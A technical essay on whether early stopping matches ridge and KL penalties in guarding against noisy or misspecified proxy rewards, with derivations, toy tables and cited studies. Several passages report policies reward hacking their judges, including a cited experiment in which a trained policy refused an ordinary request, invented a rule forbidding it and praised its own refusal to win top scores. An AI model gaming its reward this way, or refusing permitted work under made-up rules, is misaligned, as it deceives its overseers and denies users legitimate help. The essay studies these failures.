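To compare the two methods by their errors, Ali and colleagues assume that $y$ equals a true linear function of the features plus noise. The noise has mean zero, has the same variance $\tau^2$ for every example and is uncorrelated between examples. If the true parameter has coordinate $a$ along a direction, the expected squared error of gradient flow in that direction is

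$$a^2e^{-2ts}+\frac{\tau^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-ts})^2}{s}.$$

The first term comes from signal the model has not yet learned, and it falls as training continues. The second comes from noise the model has learned, and it rises. Ridge has the same two terms, with its own fractions in place of gradient flow's. At $\lambda=1/t$, the first term is never larger for early stopping than for ridge, because $e^{-ts}\le 1/(1+ts)$. The second term can be larger, but by a factor of at most $1.2985^2\approx 1.69$, because the fraction early stopping recovers is at most 1.2985 times that of ridge. Summing over directions shows that the error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the stopping time.

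This bound needs no assumption about the features or the true parameters. It also holds for predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over true parameters that vary equally in all directions around zero. They do not know whether it holds for every individual set of true parameters.

The same kind of average gives a tighter result when both methods use their best settings. The error of early stopping is then between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge. Ridge has the edge because one penalty suits every direction at once. If each true parameter has variance $\omega^2$, the expected error in a direction is smallest when the model recovers the fraction

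$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda^*},\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\tau^2}{n\,\omega^2},$$

and a ridge penalty of $\lambda^*$ achieves this everywhere. Early stopping would need a separate stopping time for each direction, $\log(1+s/\lambda^*)/s$, so any single time is a compromise. The compromise can be very cheap. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest error of early stopping was only 0.4% above that of ridge, and the largest gap at any matched pair of settings was 22%.

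Early stopping does much better than ridge on some problems, but averaging over all possible signals hides this. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on individual problems in which the data follow a linear rule plus noise that averages to zero. On every such problem, if the stopping time is inversely proportional to the ridge penalty, the error of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge. On some of them, even the best ridge penalty does worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. The fractions above suggest why. In a direction with $ts=20$, ridge leaves 4.8% of the signal unlearned, while early stopping leaves about two billionths. A ridge penalty large enough to suppress noise in weak directions therefore also leaves some of the signal unlearned in strong ones.

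### Stopping early when there is already a penalty

A developer might hope that using both limits protects twice. Sonthalia and colleagues show that it does not once the penalty is strong enough. With a penalty $\mu$ in the loss, gradient flow recovers the fraction

$$\frac{s}{s+\mu}\left(1-e^{-t(s+\mu)}\right),$$

which climbs towards $s/(s+\mu)$ and never passes it. The best fraction is $s/(s+\lambda^*)$. If $\mu$ is at least $\lambda^*$, no direction ever overshoots its best value, so further training always lowers the expected error and early stopping is never beneficial. If $\mu$ is smaller, some directions eventually learn too much noise and stopping helps. The result is an average over true parameters and needs step sizes small enough not to overshoot. Stark and Steinerberger proved the case of constant step sizes independently.

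In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 features, $\lambda^*$ was about 0.31. Stopping early reduced the error when the penalty was 0 or 0.06, but not when it was 0.31 or 0.49. The pattern was the same with features from real images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the target values were synthetic. A learning rate that decays very fast can have the same effect as a strong penalty, because training stops making progress before the model fits much noise, and ending it sooner doesn't help.

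### Kernels and other losses

The match extends to kernel regression, which fits curved functions by comparing each new input with the training inputs through a similarity measure called a kernel. The eigenvalues of the table of similarities between training inputs, divided by $n$, take the place of the $s$ values. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, turn this into a rule for when to stop. With $t$ now standing for the sum of the step sizes so far, their rule amounts to continuing as long as

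$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_i \min\{ts_i,\,1\}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4e^2\,t}.$$

The sum on the left roughly counts the directions the model has learned, so the left side estimates how much noise it has fitted. The right side is proportional to a bound on the error from signal it has not yet learned. Training stops when the noise begins to outweigh the remaining signal.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that for several standard families of functions, the error at this stopping time shrinks as fast as any method can achieve as the sample size grows. Kernel ridge regression satisfies the same type of bound when nearly the same inequality sets its penalty. In simulations with a piecewise linear function and more than 50 examples, their rule gave lower errors than setting aside half the data to detect the turning point.

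Early stopping can therefore pass the access test for noise. The rule needs only the eigenvalues, which the developer can compute, and the noise level, which can be estimated from the same data. But the rule assumes that the kernel can represent the true function. Raskutti and colleagues are unsure how well it would work otherwise and suggest that held-out data might then be more reliable.

Squared error is not essential either. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, consider any loss $f$ that is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and whose slope does not change too abruptly. A sufficiently small gradient step from $\theta_0$ then moves the parameters closer to every point $z$ that has a lower loss than the point the step reaches. The squared distance to $z$ falls by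 at least twice the step size times the remaining difference in loss. Adding this up over a run of total time $t$, which ends at $\theta_t$, gives

$$f(\theta_t)-f(z)\le\frac{1}{2t}\left(\|\theta_0-z\|^2-\|\theta_t-z\|^2\right).$$

From this inequality they derive upper and lower limits on the penalized loss of the stopped model:

$$\min_z\left\{f(z)+\tfrac{1}{4t}\|z-\theta_0\|^2\right\}\le f(\theta_t)+\tfrac{1}{4t}\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|^2\le\min_z\left\{f(z)+\tfrac{1}{t}\|z-\theta_0\|^2\right\}.$$

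The stopped model therefore does at least as well on a ridge objective with coefficient $1/(4t)$ as the best achievable value on the same objective with coefficient $1/t$. The least-squares match at $\lambda=1/t$ has a coefficient of $1/(2t)$, which lies between the two. Distances are measured from the starting parameters, as they would be when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, rather than from zero. Paik and colleagues also find an exact match in a special case where KL divergence replaces squared distance, which is closer to the case of a policy.

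These limits are looser than the least-squares results, and they concern the training objective rather than the error on new data. Still, in simulations of linear, logistic and Poisson regression, early stopping and ridge had similar lowest errors, and neither was consistently better.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that for convex, smooth losses, the stopped parameters and their ridge counterparts differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. But in logistic regression with more parameters than examples, the distance between the two can grow without limit in the worst case.

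Early stopping still helps there. If training continues indefinitely, the parameters grow without bound and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, even when the labels are partly random. Wu and colleagues show that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. On a broad class of problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to classify well, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Their stopping time depends on the true parameters, so the theorem shows that a good time exists but not how to find it.

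A reward model that learns only its last layer from preference pairs is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Early stopping can keep such a model from predicting a near-certain preference for every pair on which labelers disagree. This improves the proxy by limiting how closely it is fitted to the labels, but it does not limit how far a policy is optimized against it.

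### Where the match breaks

The derivation assumes that all parameters share the same step size. *Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) shows that when step sizes differ in a linear model, the early-stopped model matches a ridge model with a separate penalty for each parameter. Each penalty depends on both the parameter's step size and the variance of the corresponding feature. For a low-variance feature, doubling the step size roughly halves the matching penalty.

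Yilmaz and Heckel's result does not cover optimizers that keep changing each parameter's step size according to its recent gradients, such as Adam, a common choice for training language models. In the extreme case, if an optimizer made each direction's step size proportional to $1/s$, every direction would learn at the same rate. Stopping early would then shrink all directions equally and no longer hold back the weak ones. Adam does not equalize directions this completely, but to the extent that it speeds up weak directions, it weakens the protection that the least-squares theory describes.

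Random sampling of data also matters. Wu and colleagues construct linear regression problems on which a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, does far better than gradient descent on the whole dataset with the best stopping time. The two methods therefore do not always provide the same protection, even in a linear model. Fine-tuning a language model is usually both stochastic and nonconvex, and Paik and colleagues leave both kinds of training to future work.

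In neural networks, early stopping and a ridge penalty can behave differently. Yilmaz and Heckel trained a two-layer network on artificial data. As they relaxed the ridge penalty, the network's error fell, rose and then fell again. When they instead trained without a penalty, the error did not fall a second time as training continued. They also trained a five-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. There the error fell a second time with both methods, but ridge reached its best performance at two quite different penalty strengths, while early stopping reached its best only once.

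If a network's parameters stay close enough to their starting values, it can behave much like a linear model, and the least-squares theory would apply approximately. Light fine-tuning might meet this condition. But Yilmaz and Heckel found that the double fall in their two-layer network occurred outside the range where a linear approximation is accurate, so the theory may not hold for longer runs.

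### Noise is not the same as a wrong objective

The theorems that compare errors on new data mostly assume that the training target is right on average. A proxy reward can be wrong on average. A small linear example shows how much this changes. Let a model have two parameters, one in a strong direction with $s_1=1$ and one in a weak direction with $s_2=0.01$, and let the true and proxy rewards be

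$$J(\theta)=-\tfrac12\sum_i s_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,\qquad \hat J(\theta)=-\tfrac12\sum_i s_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*-b_i)^2.$$

The vector $b$ is the proxy's error, and there is no noise. Gradient flow on the proxy, starting from zero, brings each parameter to $(1-e^{-ts_i})(\theta_i^*+b_i)$.

In the first case, the best parameters are $\theta^*=(1,0)$ and the proxy's error is $b=(0,10)$, entirely in the weak direction. In the second, $\theta^*=(0,10)$ and $b=(1,0)$, so the error is entirely in the strong direction. The table gives the change in true reward since the start of training, as a share of the largest possible gain.

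| Stopping time $t$ | Error in the weak direction | Error in the strong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +86% | −38% |
| 4 | +99.8% | −89% |
| 20 | +97% | −67% |
| 100 | +60% | −14% |
| Convergence | 0% | 0% |

When the error is in the weak direction, true reward rises and then falls, as is typical of overoptimization, and stopping near $t=4$ captures almost all of the gain. Stopping at $t=4$ is close to the worst choice when the error is in the strong direction, because training fits the error before the useful part. A ridge penalty of $1/4$ gives the same pattern, with +96% when the error is in the weak direction and −56% when it is in the strong direction.

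The proxy's optimum is $(1,10)$ in both cases, so the proxy reward and the training run are identical. A developer who sees only the proxy reward therefore cannot tell which column applies, and no stopping rule based on the run alone can do well in both. Raskutti and colleagues can base their stopping rule on the training data because they assume that the errors are noise.

Early stopping helps against noise because it limits movement most along the directions where noise causes the most error. In the least-squares solution, noise adds an error with variance $\tau^2/(ns)$ along each direction, which is a hundred times larger at $s=0.01$ than at $s=1$. Systematic error has no similar tendency to concentrate where $s$ is small.

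The calculation that gave $\lambda^*$ makes this more precise. Suppose the proxy's error along a direction has an average square of $b^2$ and is unrelated to the true parameters. The ideal ridge penalty for that direction becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n\,\omega^2}+\frac{s\,b^2}{\omega^2}.$$

The noise term is the same in every direction and vanishes as data accumulate. The systematic error term does not shrink with more data, and if $b^2$ is similar across directions, it is largest in the strong ones. In that case, early stopping restrains the weak directions most when it should restrain the strong ones most, because its penalty, $s/(e^{ts}-1)$, decreases as $s$ grows.

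Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels, offers some evidence beyond this toy example. The teacher's mistakes are a systematic error in the student's objective. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. They find that when data are abundant, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but they also observe that overtraining can later degrade its performance. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks that learn only their output layer. For some targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, which is a large improvement when the teacher's error is small. For other targets and stopping times, the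 student improves less or not at all. Early stopping can therefore help when the objective is systematically wrong, but whether it does depends on both the target and the stopping time.

The reward-model bias towards longer summaries that Stiennon and colleagues measured is plausibly an error in a strong direction, since length varies so much between responses. Early stopping can limit such a bias when the proxy rewards a change in the right direction but too much of it. Suppose the best value of the strong parameter is 1 and the proxy's optimum is 2. Stopping at $t=\log 2$, or about 0.7, gives exactly the right value, but by then the model has learned only 0.7% of what it could in the weak direction.

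## Is early stopping of a policy equivalent to a KL penalty?

A ridge penalty grows as a model's parameters move. A policy's outputs matter more than its parameters, so the closer counterpart for a policy is the KL penalty, which grows as the output probabilities change. In one idealized case, each stopping time gives exactly the same policy as one particular KL penalty weight $\beta$. Where this equivalence holds, a developer who already stops at the right time gains nothing by switching to a KL penalty.

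### The exact match

Suppose that the policy picks a whole response $y$ to a prompt in a single decision, and that the proxy reward $r(y)$ stays fixed. Suppose also that training follows the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that this update has a simple form, which it traces to earlier work by Kakade, if the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every action. The update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its advantage, meaning the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With one decision and step size $\eta$, this becomes

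$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z_t}.$$

The average reward drops out because subtracting the same number from every reward changes only the rescaling factor $Z_t$. Every step multiplies by the same exponential, so after $t$ steps

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta t\,r(y)}.$$

Now consider a run with a KL penalty that trains to convergence. Let $\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z_\beta$. Writing out the logarithms shows that for any policy $\pi$,

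$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The penalized run therefore ends at $\pi_\beta$, which is the policy that early stopping reaches when

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

Doubling the number of steps is the same as halving the penalty weight.

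*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) obtains the same sequence of policies from mirror descent, in which each step maximizes the proxy reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. Taking $t$ of these steps produces the same policy as a single maximization in which the KL divergence is measured from the initial policy and its coefficient is $t$ times smaller.

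The equation for $\pi_\beta$ also implies that no other policy earns more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. If the starting policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, then after $t$ steps the proxy reward has risen by $\eta t$ and the KL divergence is $(\eta t)^2/2$. In this case the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, much as Gao and colleagues measured in their PPO runs.

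### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy can give a useless response, a good one or an exploit that fools the proxy. Their starting probabilities are 0.8999, 0.1 and 0.0001; their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3; and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2.

| $\eta t$ | Matching $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
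| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.27 | 22% | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6.47 | 72% | 2.40 | −1.20 |

True reward peaks at about 0.40 near $\eta t=2.2$, where the KL divergence is 0.7 nats. A developer can reach this peak by stopping there or by setting $\beta$ to about 0.45. Neither method can exceed it, because both follow the same path.

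The turning point has a simple interpretation. If $v(y)$ is the true reward, differentiating its average along the path gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]}{d(\eta t)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r,v).$$

True reward rises as long as proxy and true reward are positively correlated across the current policy's responses. At first, nearly all the variation is between the useless response and the good one, and the proxy ranks those correctly. As the exploit becomes more common, it dominates the covariance, which turns negative.

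Making an exploit rarer at the start delays it less than one might expect. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs under a KL penalty as their starting ratio times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in proxy reward. The exploit therefore overtakes the good response at $\eta t=\log(0.1/0.0001)/2\approx 3.5$. If the exploit started another thousand times rarer, it would overtake at 6.9, after only twice as many steps.

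*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that training under a tighter KL limit still maximizes the same flawed proxy, only over fewer policies. It argues for correcting the reward instead, and notes that some recent large training runs have succeeded without an explicit KL penalty. Those runs trained models to reason, one of them with rule-based rewards, so they may have needed less protection against a faulty reward model.

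### What breaks the match

With an unrestricted policy, a penalized run that converges ends at $\pi_\beta$ with any algorithm, but an early-stopped policy depends on the path training took. The two policies therefore differ once training departs from the exponential update, and that departure can help or hurt.

For a policy with one parameter per response, the ordinary gradient for a response is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives this formula for the general case. The extra factor makes the probability of a rare response change very slowly. In the example above, the good response is a thousand times more common than the exploit, so very small ordinary gradient steps make it nearly certain long before the exploit becomes likely. At a KL divergence of 2.27 nats, true reward is above 0.99, compared with 0.10 on the exponential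 path. But if the true rewards of the last two responses were −2 and 1, the same steps would take true reward almost to −2, compared with −0.86 on the exponential path. Ordinary gradients favour whatever the policy already does fairly often, so they protect against exploits only if the exploits are rare.

**Several decisions in sequence.** A language model chooses a response one token at a time, and the value of an early token depends on how the policy will continue. As *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes it, the natural policy gradient then gives

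$$\pi_t(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\eta\,Q_i(s,a)\Big),$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after action $a$ in situation $s$ if the policy at step $i$ makes all later choices. The exponent is no longer a fixed reward multiplied by $t$.

For example, suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. A ends the response with a proxy reward of 1. B leads to a second choice, where the starting policy earns 3 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. Under a KL penalty of 0.5, the optimal policy chooses B 85% of the time. With early stopping at $\eta t=2$, the policy chooses B 20% of the time if training takes one large step, 59% with two steps and 83% with twenty. Under the starting policy, B earns only 0.3 on average, compared with 1 for A, so a single large step moves the policy away from B before the second choice has improved.

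As the steps shrink, the sum in the exponent approaches the logarithm of the starting policy's average of $e^{\eta t r}$ over the ways of continuing after B. The KL penalty gives B exactly this weight. For a sequence of decisions, early stopping therefore matches the penalty when the steps are very small but not when they are large, provided that each update is otherwise exact.

A language model uses the same parameters for many responses, so a step that makes one padded summary more likely will usually make others more likely too. The natural gradient then replaces each action's advantage with the best approximation the parameters can express, weighting the fit by how likely the current policy is to take each action. This approximation changes as the policy changes, so successive steps may not add up to a multiple of the proxy reward. A penalized run may also fail to reach $\pi_\beta$, because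 the model may be unable to represent it.

The exact update raises the probability of every high-scoring response, including those that nobody has sampled. In practice, training relies on samples, and a batch of 1,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of containing an exploit that the policy produces with probability 0.0001. Until the exploit is sampled, training can raise its probability only indirectly, through the parameters it shares with other responses. Sampling noise also moves the policy in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without adding proxy reward.

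PPO, the algorithm used in most of the language-model experiments, is close to the ideal. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a version of PPO with a KL penalty is approximately equivalent to both the natural policy gradient and mirror descent. This penalty is measured from a recent policy, not the starting one, so it acts as $1/\eta$ and mainly sets the speed of training. The match between early stopping and a KL penalty to the starting policy is therefore a reasonable first guess for PPO, but only experiments can show how well it holds under the approximations.

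### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size and varied only the weight of the penalty. With larger weights, the KL divergence levelled off and the gold reward settled earlier in training. But at any given divergence, the gold reward was the same regardless of the weight. A similar pattern appears in image generators.

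At the same KL divergence, the proxy reward was higher with a penalty than without one. If early stopping were exactly equivalent to a KL penalty, the proxy reward would depend only on KL divergence. Unpenalized PPO probably makes some changes that increase KL divergence without raising the proxy reward, and a penalty discourages those changes.

Gao and colleagues were also puzzled that PPO's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty measured from the initial policy. The idealized theory does not explain this, because in that theory the policy follows the same path under both. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings and warn that other settings might give different results.

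In a more recent experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models as judges to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, that the much larger gpt-oss-120b gave to responses. The larger model then served as the gold standard. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies trained with them came to earn nearly the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would help, using the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter policy. They compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty, and the policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

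Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier result, but it is a weaker test of the match. They compared the runs by training step, not at equal KL divergence, so they did not measure the frontier. Their penalty weights may also have been too small to matter. The training algorithm divides each group of scores by its standard deviation, so the rewards have a spread of about 1. On the exact path with normally distributed scores, a weight of 0.1 would still allow a divergence of $1/(2\times0.1^2)=50$ nats. This estimate is rough because the judge's scores cannot exceed 9, but it suggests that even the strongest penalty in the sweep could have let the policy move well past its peak.

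When the judges reasoned before scoring, gold scores instead kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then quickly. The best-studied policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that prohibited them and praise its own refusal. When a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy refused in this way and the gold judge gave it a 9. All 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected followed this strategy. These runs had no KL penalty, and ending them before the rapid rise might have avoided the worst of the behaviour. But the gold score gave no reason to stop, and a reward-KL frontier drawn from it would have made the longest runs look best.

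Other studies report clear benefits from a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, PPO optimizing an ordinary proxy did much better with a penalty than without one. This result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' if the unpenalized policy was trained for too long, because stopping it earlier could have brought the same benefit. The comparison still shows that a penalty helps a developer who would otherwise train for too long.

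An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) poses a stronger challenge. One group of runs measured the penalty from a reference policy that was reset to the current policy after each stage. Another kept the original reference and weakened the penalty to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. By the argument above, both have the same optimal policy at every stage. But the weakening schedule did notably better than a fixed penalty and worse than the resets. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model has worked well so far. So in real training, the path the policy takes can affect true reward, and some methods may improve the frontier.

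### When a small KL divergence buys a large exploit

All of this assumes that KL divergence sensibly measures how far a policy has moved. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail badly if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. The proxy reward is $r=v+e$, where $v$ is the true reward and $e$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $z$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $z$ grows, meaning $\exp(az)\Pr(e>z)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$.

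Their construction changes the policy in only one way. It raises the total probability of responses with errors above a threshold $z$ to $c/z$, for some constant $c$, and scales all other responses down slightly. The average error then rises by at least about $c$, since the policy gains at least $z$ with probability $c/z$. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{z}\,\log\frac{c/z}{\Pr(e>z)}.$$

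With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $z$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. This holds however large $c$ is, so there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

For example, let $\Pr(e>z)=z^{-3}$ for $z\ge1$, and let $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, which raises the proxy reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the policy gives an extreme response once in 100,000 times, and the proxy reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise it by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. When the errors are independent of quality, the extreme responses are no better than average, so true reward does not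 change.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that a run with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow, which may still raise true reward. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence at a fixed value or adjusting the penalty to hold it there. Once the divergence reaches the cap, a policy can earn more proxy reward only by using the same amount of divergence differently. It can make its exploits more extreme while exploiting less often or giving up some quality elsewhere. A policy loses less by giving up quality when its proxy reward is already large, so they expect true reward to end up near its starting level.

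This weakens the case for using KL divergence to decide when to stop, because a low divergence does not show that the gain in proxy reward is real. A low divergence does limit the loss in average true reward if true reward has light tails. If true reward under the starting policy is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the inequality that bounds the gain from $\kappa$ nats of divergence also bounds the loss, at $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$. A policy stopped at 0.02 nats can therefore lose at most $0.2\sigma$, whatever the proxy's errors look like. At 20 nats the limit is $6.3\sigma$, which is too loose to be very useful. If some rare responses are catastrophically bad, so that true reward has a heavy lower tail, even a tiny divergence can allow a large loss.

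The evidence so far on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous for random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so more extreme errors could exist.

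Light tails are not enough to prevent overoptimization, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if true reward has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence. Independence also fails in the three-response example, where the largest error is only 5 but belongs to the worst response. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail but not this problem, since policies still hacked judges with a top score of 9. Clipping can also introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep its losses from becoming very large.

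Another option is to measure distance in a way that makes extreme changes in probability expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. The version of order 2 is

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^2\right].$$

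With a threshold of one million, the policy makes the extreme responses $10^{13}$ times more likely. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, while the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 18. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, which included artificial heavy-tailed errors and attacks on individual tokens, higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did. A LessWrong forum discussion, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, proposes a simpler rule, which is to cap how much more likely any action may become.

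These measures are harder to monitor during training than KL divergence because they depend on rare responses that samples tend to miss. A batch of 1,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of containing an exploit that the policy uses once in 100,000 responses. This rarity also offers some protection, since trial-and-error training cannot directly reinforce a response that never appears. The heavy-tail problem is therefore most serious for errors that are large but common enough to appear in training.

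## Can training be stopped at the right point without knowing the true reward?

Early stopping and a KL penalty both require the developer to choose a setting. The earlier two-parameter example showed that the proxy reward alone cannot determine that setting, so a stopping rule needs some information about the true reward from outside the run. It may need very little. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, base their KL budget largely on the amount of preference data. Other rules use a bound on the proxy's error, a sample of true scores, the typical features of the starting policy's responses, or regular evaluations during training.

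### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that provably ends training before true reward can fall. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

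These frequencies form a vector $\rho_\pi$ with one entry for each pair of state and action. If $R$ and $\hat R$ are the vectors of true and proxy rewards for the same pairs, the policy's average total reward is $J(\pi)=\rho_\pi\cdot R$ under the true reward and $\hat J(\pi)=\rho_\pi\cdot\hat R$ under the proxy. Each policy is a point and each reward is a direction, and a policy's average total reward is higher the further the point lies in that direction.

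The points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state, and a policy on a face never takes some particular action. The frequencies also have to be consistent with one another, since a policy can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. The polytope therefore has fewer dimensions than the vector has entries, and only the part of a reward that lies within those dimensions affects how policies rank. Call this part $MR$ for the true reward and $M\hat R$ for the proxy. The two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when $MR$ and $M\hat R$ point the same way. The angle $\theta$ between them measures how far the proxy points in the wrong direction. (Here $\theta$ is an angle, not a set of parameters.)

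When a policy makes a single decision, such as choosing a whole response to one prompt, the matrix $M$ only subtracts the mean reward, so $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward, with every possible response counted equally. A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of 30°, and 0.5 to 60°.

Suppose that optimization always moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, it moves straight along $M\hat R$, and true reward also rises as long as $\theta$ is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it bends to follow that face, and the new direction may lower true reward. Each further face can bend the path again, and the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimization continues. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms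 to roughly follow this kind of path.

This explanation differs from the one Gao and colleagues gave for language models, in which outputs move outside the range where the reward model is accurate. In the polytope, the proxy's error is fixed from the start, and true reward falls because no remaining change to the policy improves both rewards.

### The stopping rule

Consider a step from one policy to the next, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the step and the proxy direction. The angle between the step and the true reward is at most $\varphi+\theta$. If this sum is 90° or less, true reward cannot fall. If it is more, true reward falls in the case where it tilts away from the step by the full $\theta$. The condition $\varphi+\theta>90°$ is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$, and $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the length of $M\hat R$. The rule is therefore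 to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\|\rho_{\pi_{i+1}}-\rho_{\pi_i}\|}<\sin\theta\,\|M\hat R\|.$$

Inside the polytope the left side equals $\|M\hat R\|$, so training can continue until the rate of gain drops to $\sin\theta$ times its initial value. That threshold is 17% of the initial rate for an angle of 10°, 50% for 30°, and 87% for 60°.

For example, let $M\hat R$ have length 1. The path runs straight for one unit, meets a face, then slides along it for another unit at 70° to the proxy direction. The table shows the gain for three true rewards of the same length.

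| Direction of true reward | First segment | Second segment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the proxy | +1.00 | +0.34 | 1.34 |
| 30° from the proxy, towards the second segment | +0.87 | +0.77 | 1.63 |
| 30° from the proxy, away from the second segment | +0.87 | −0.17 | 0.69 |

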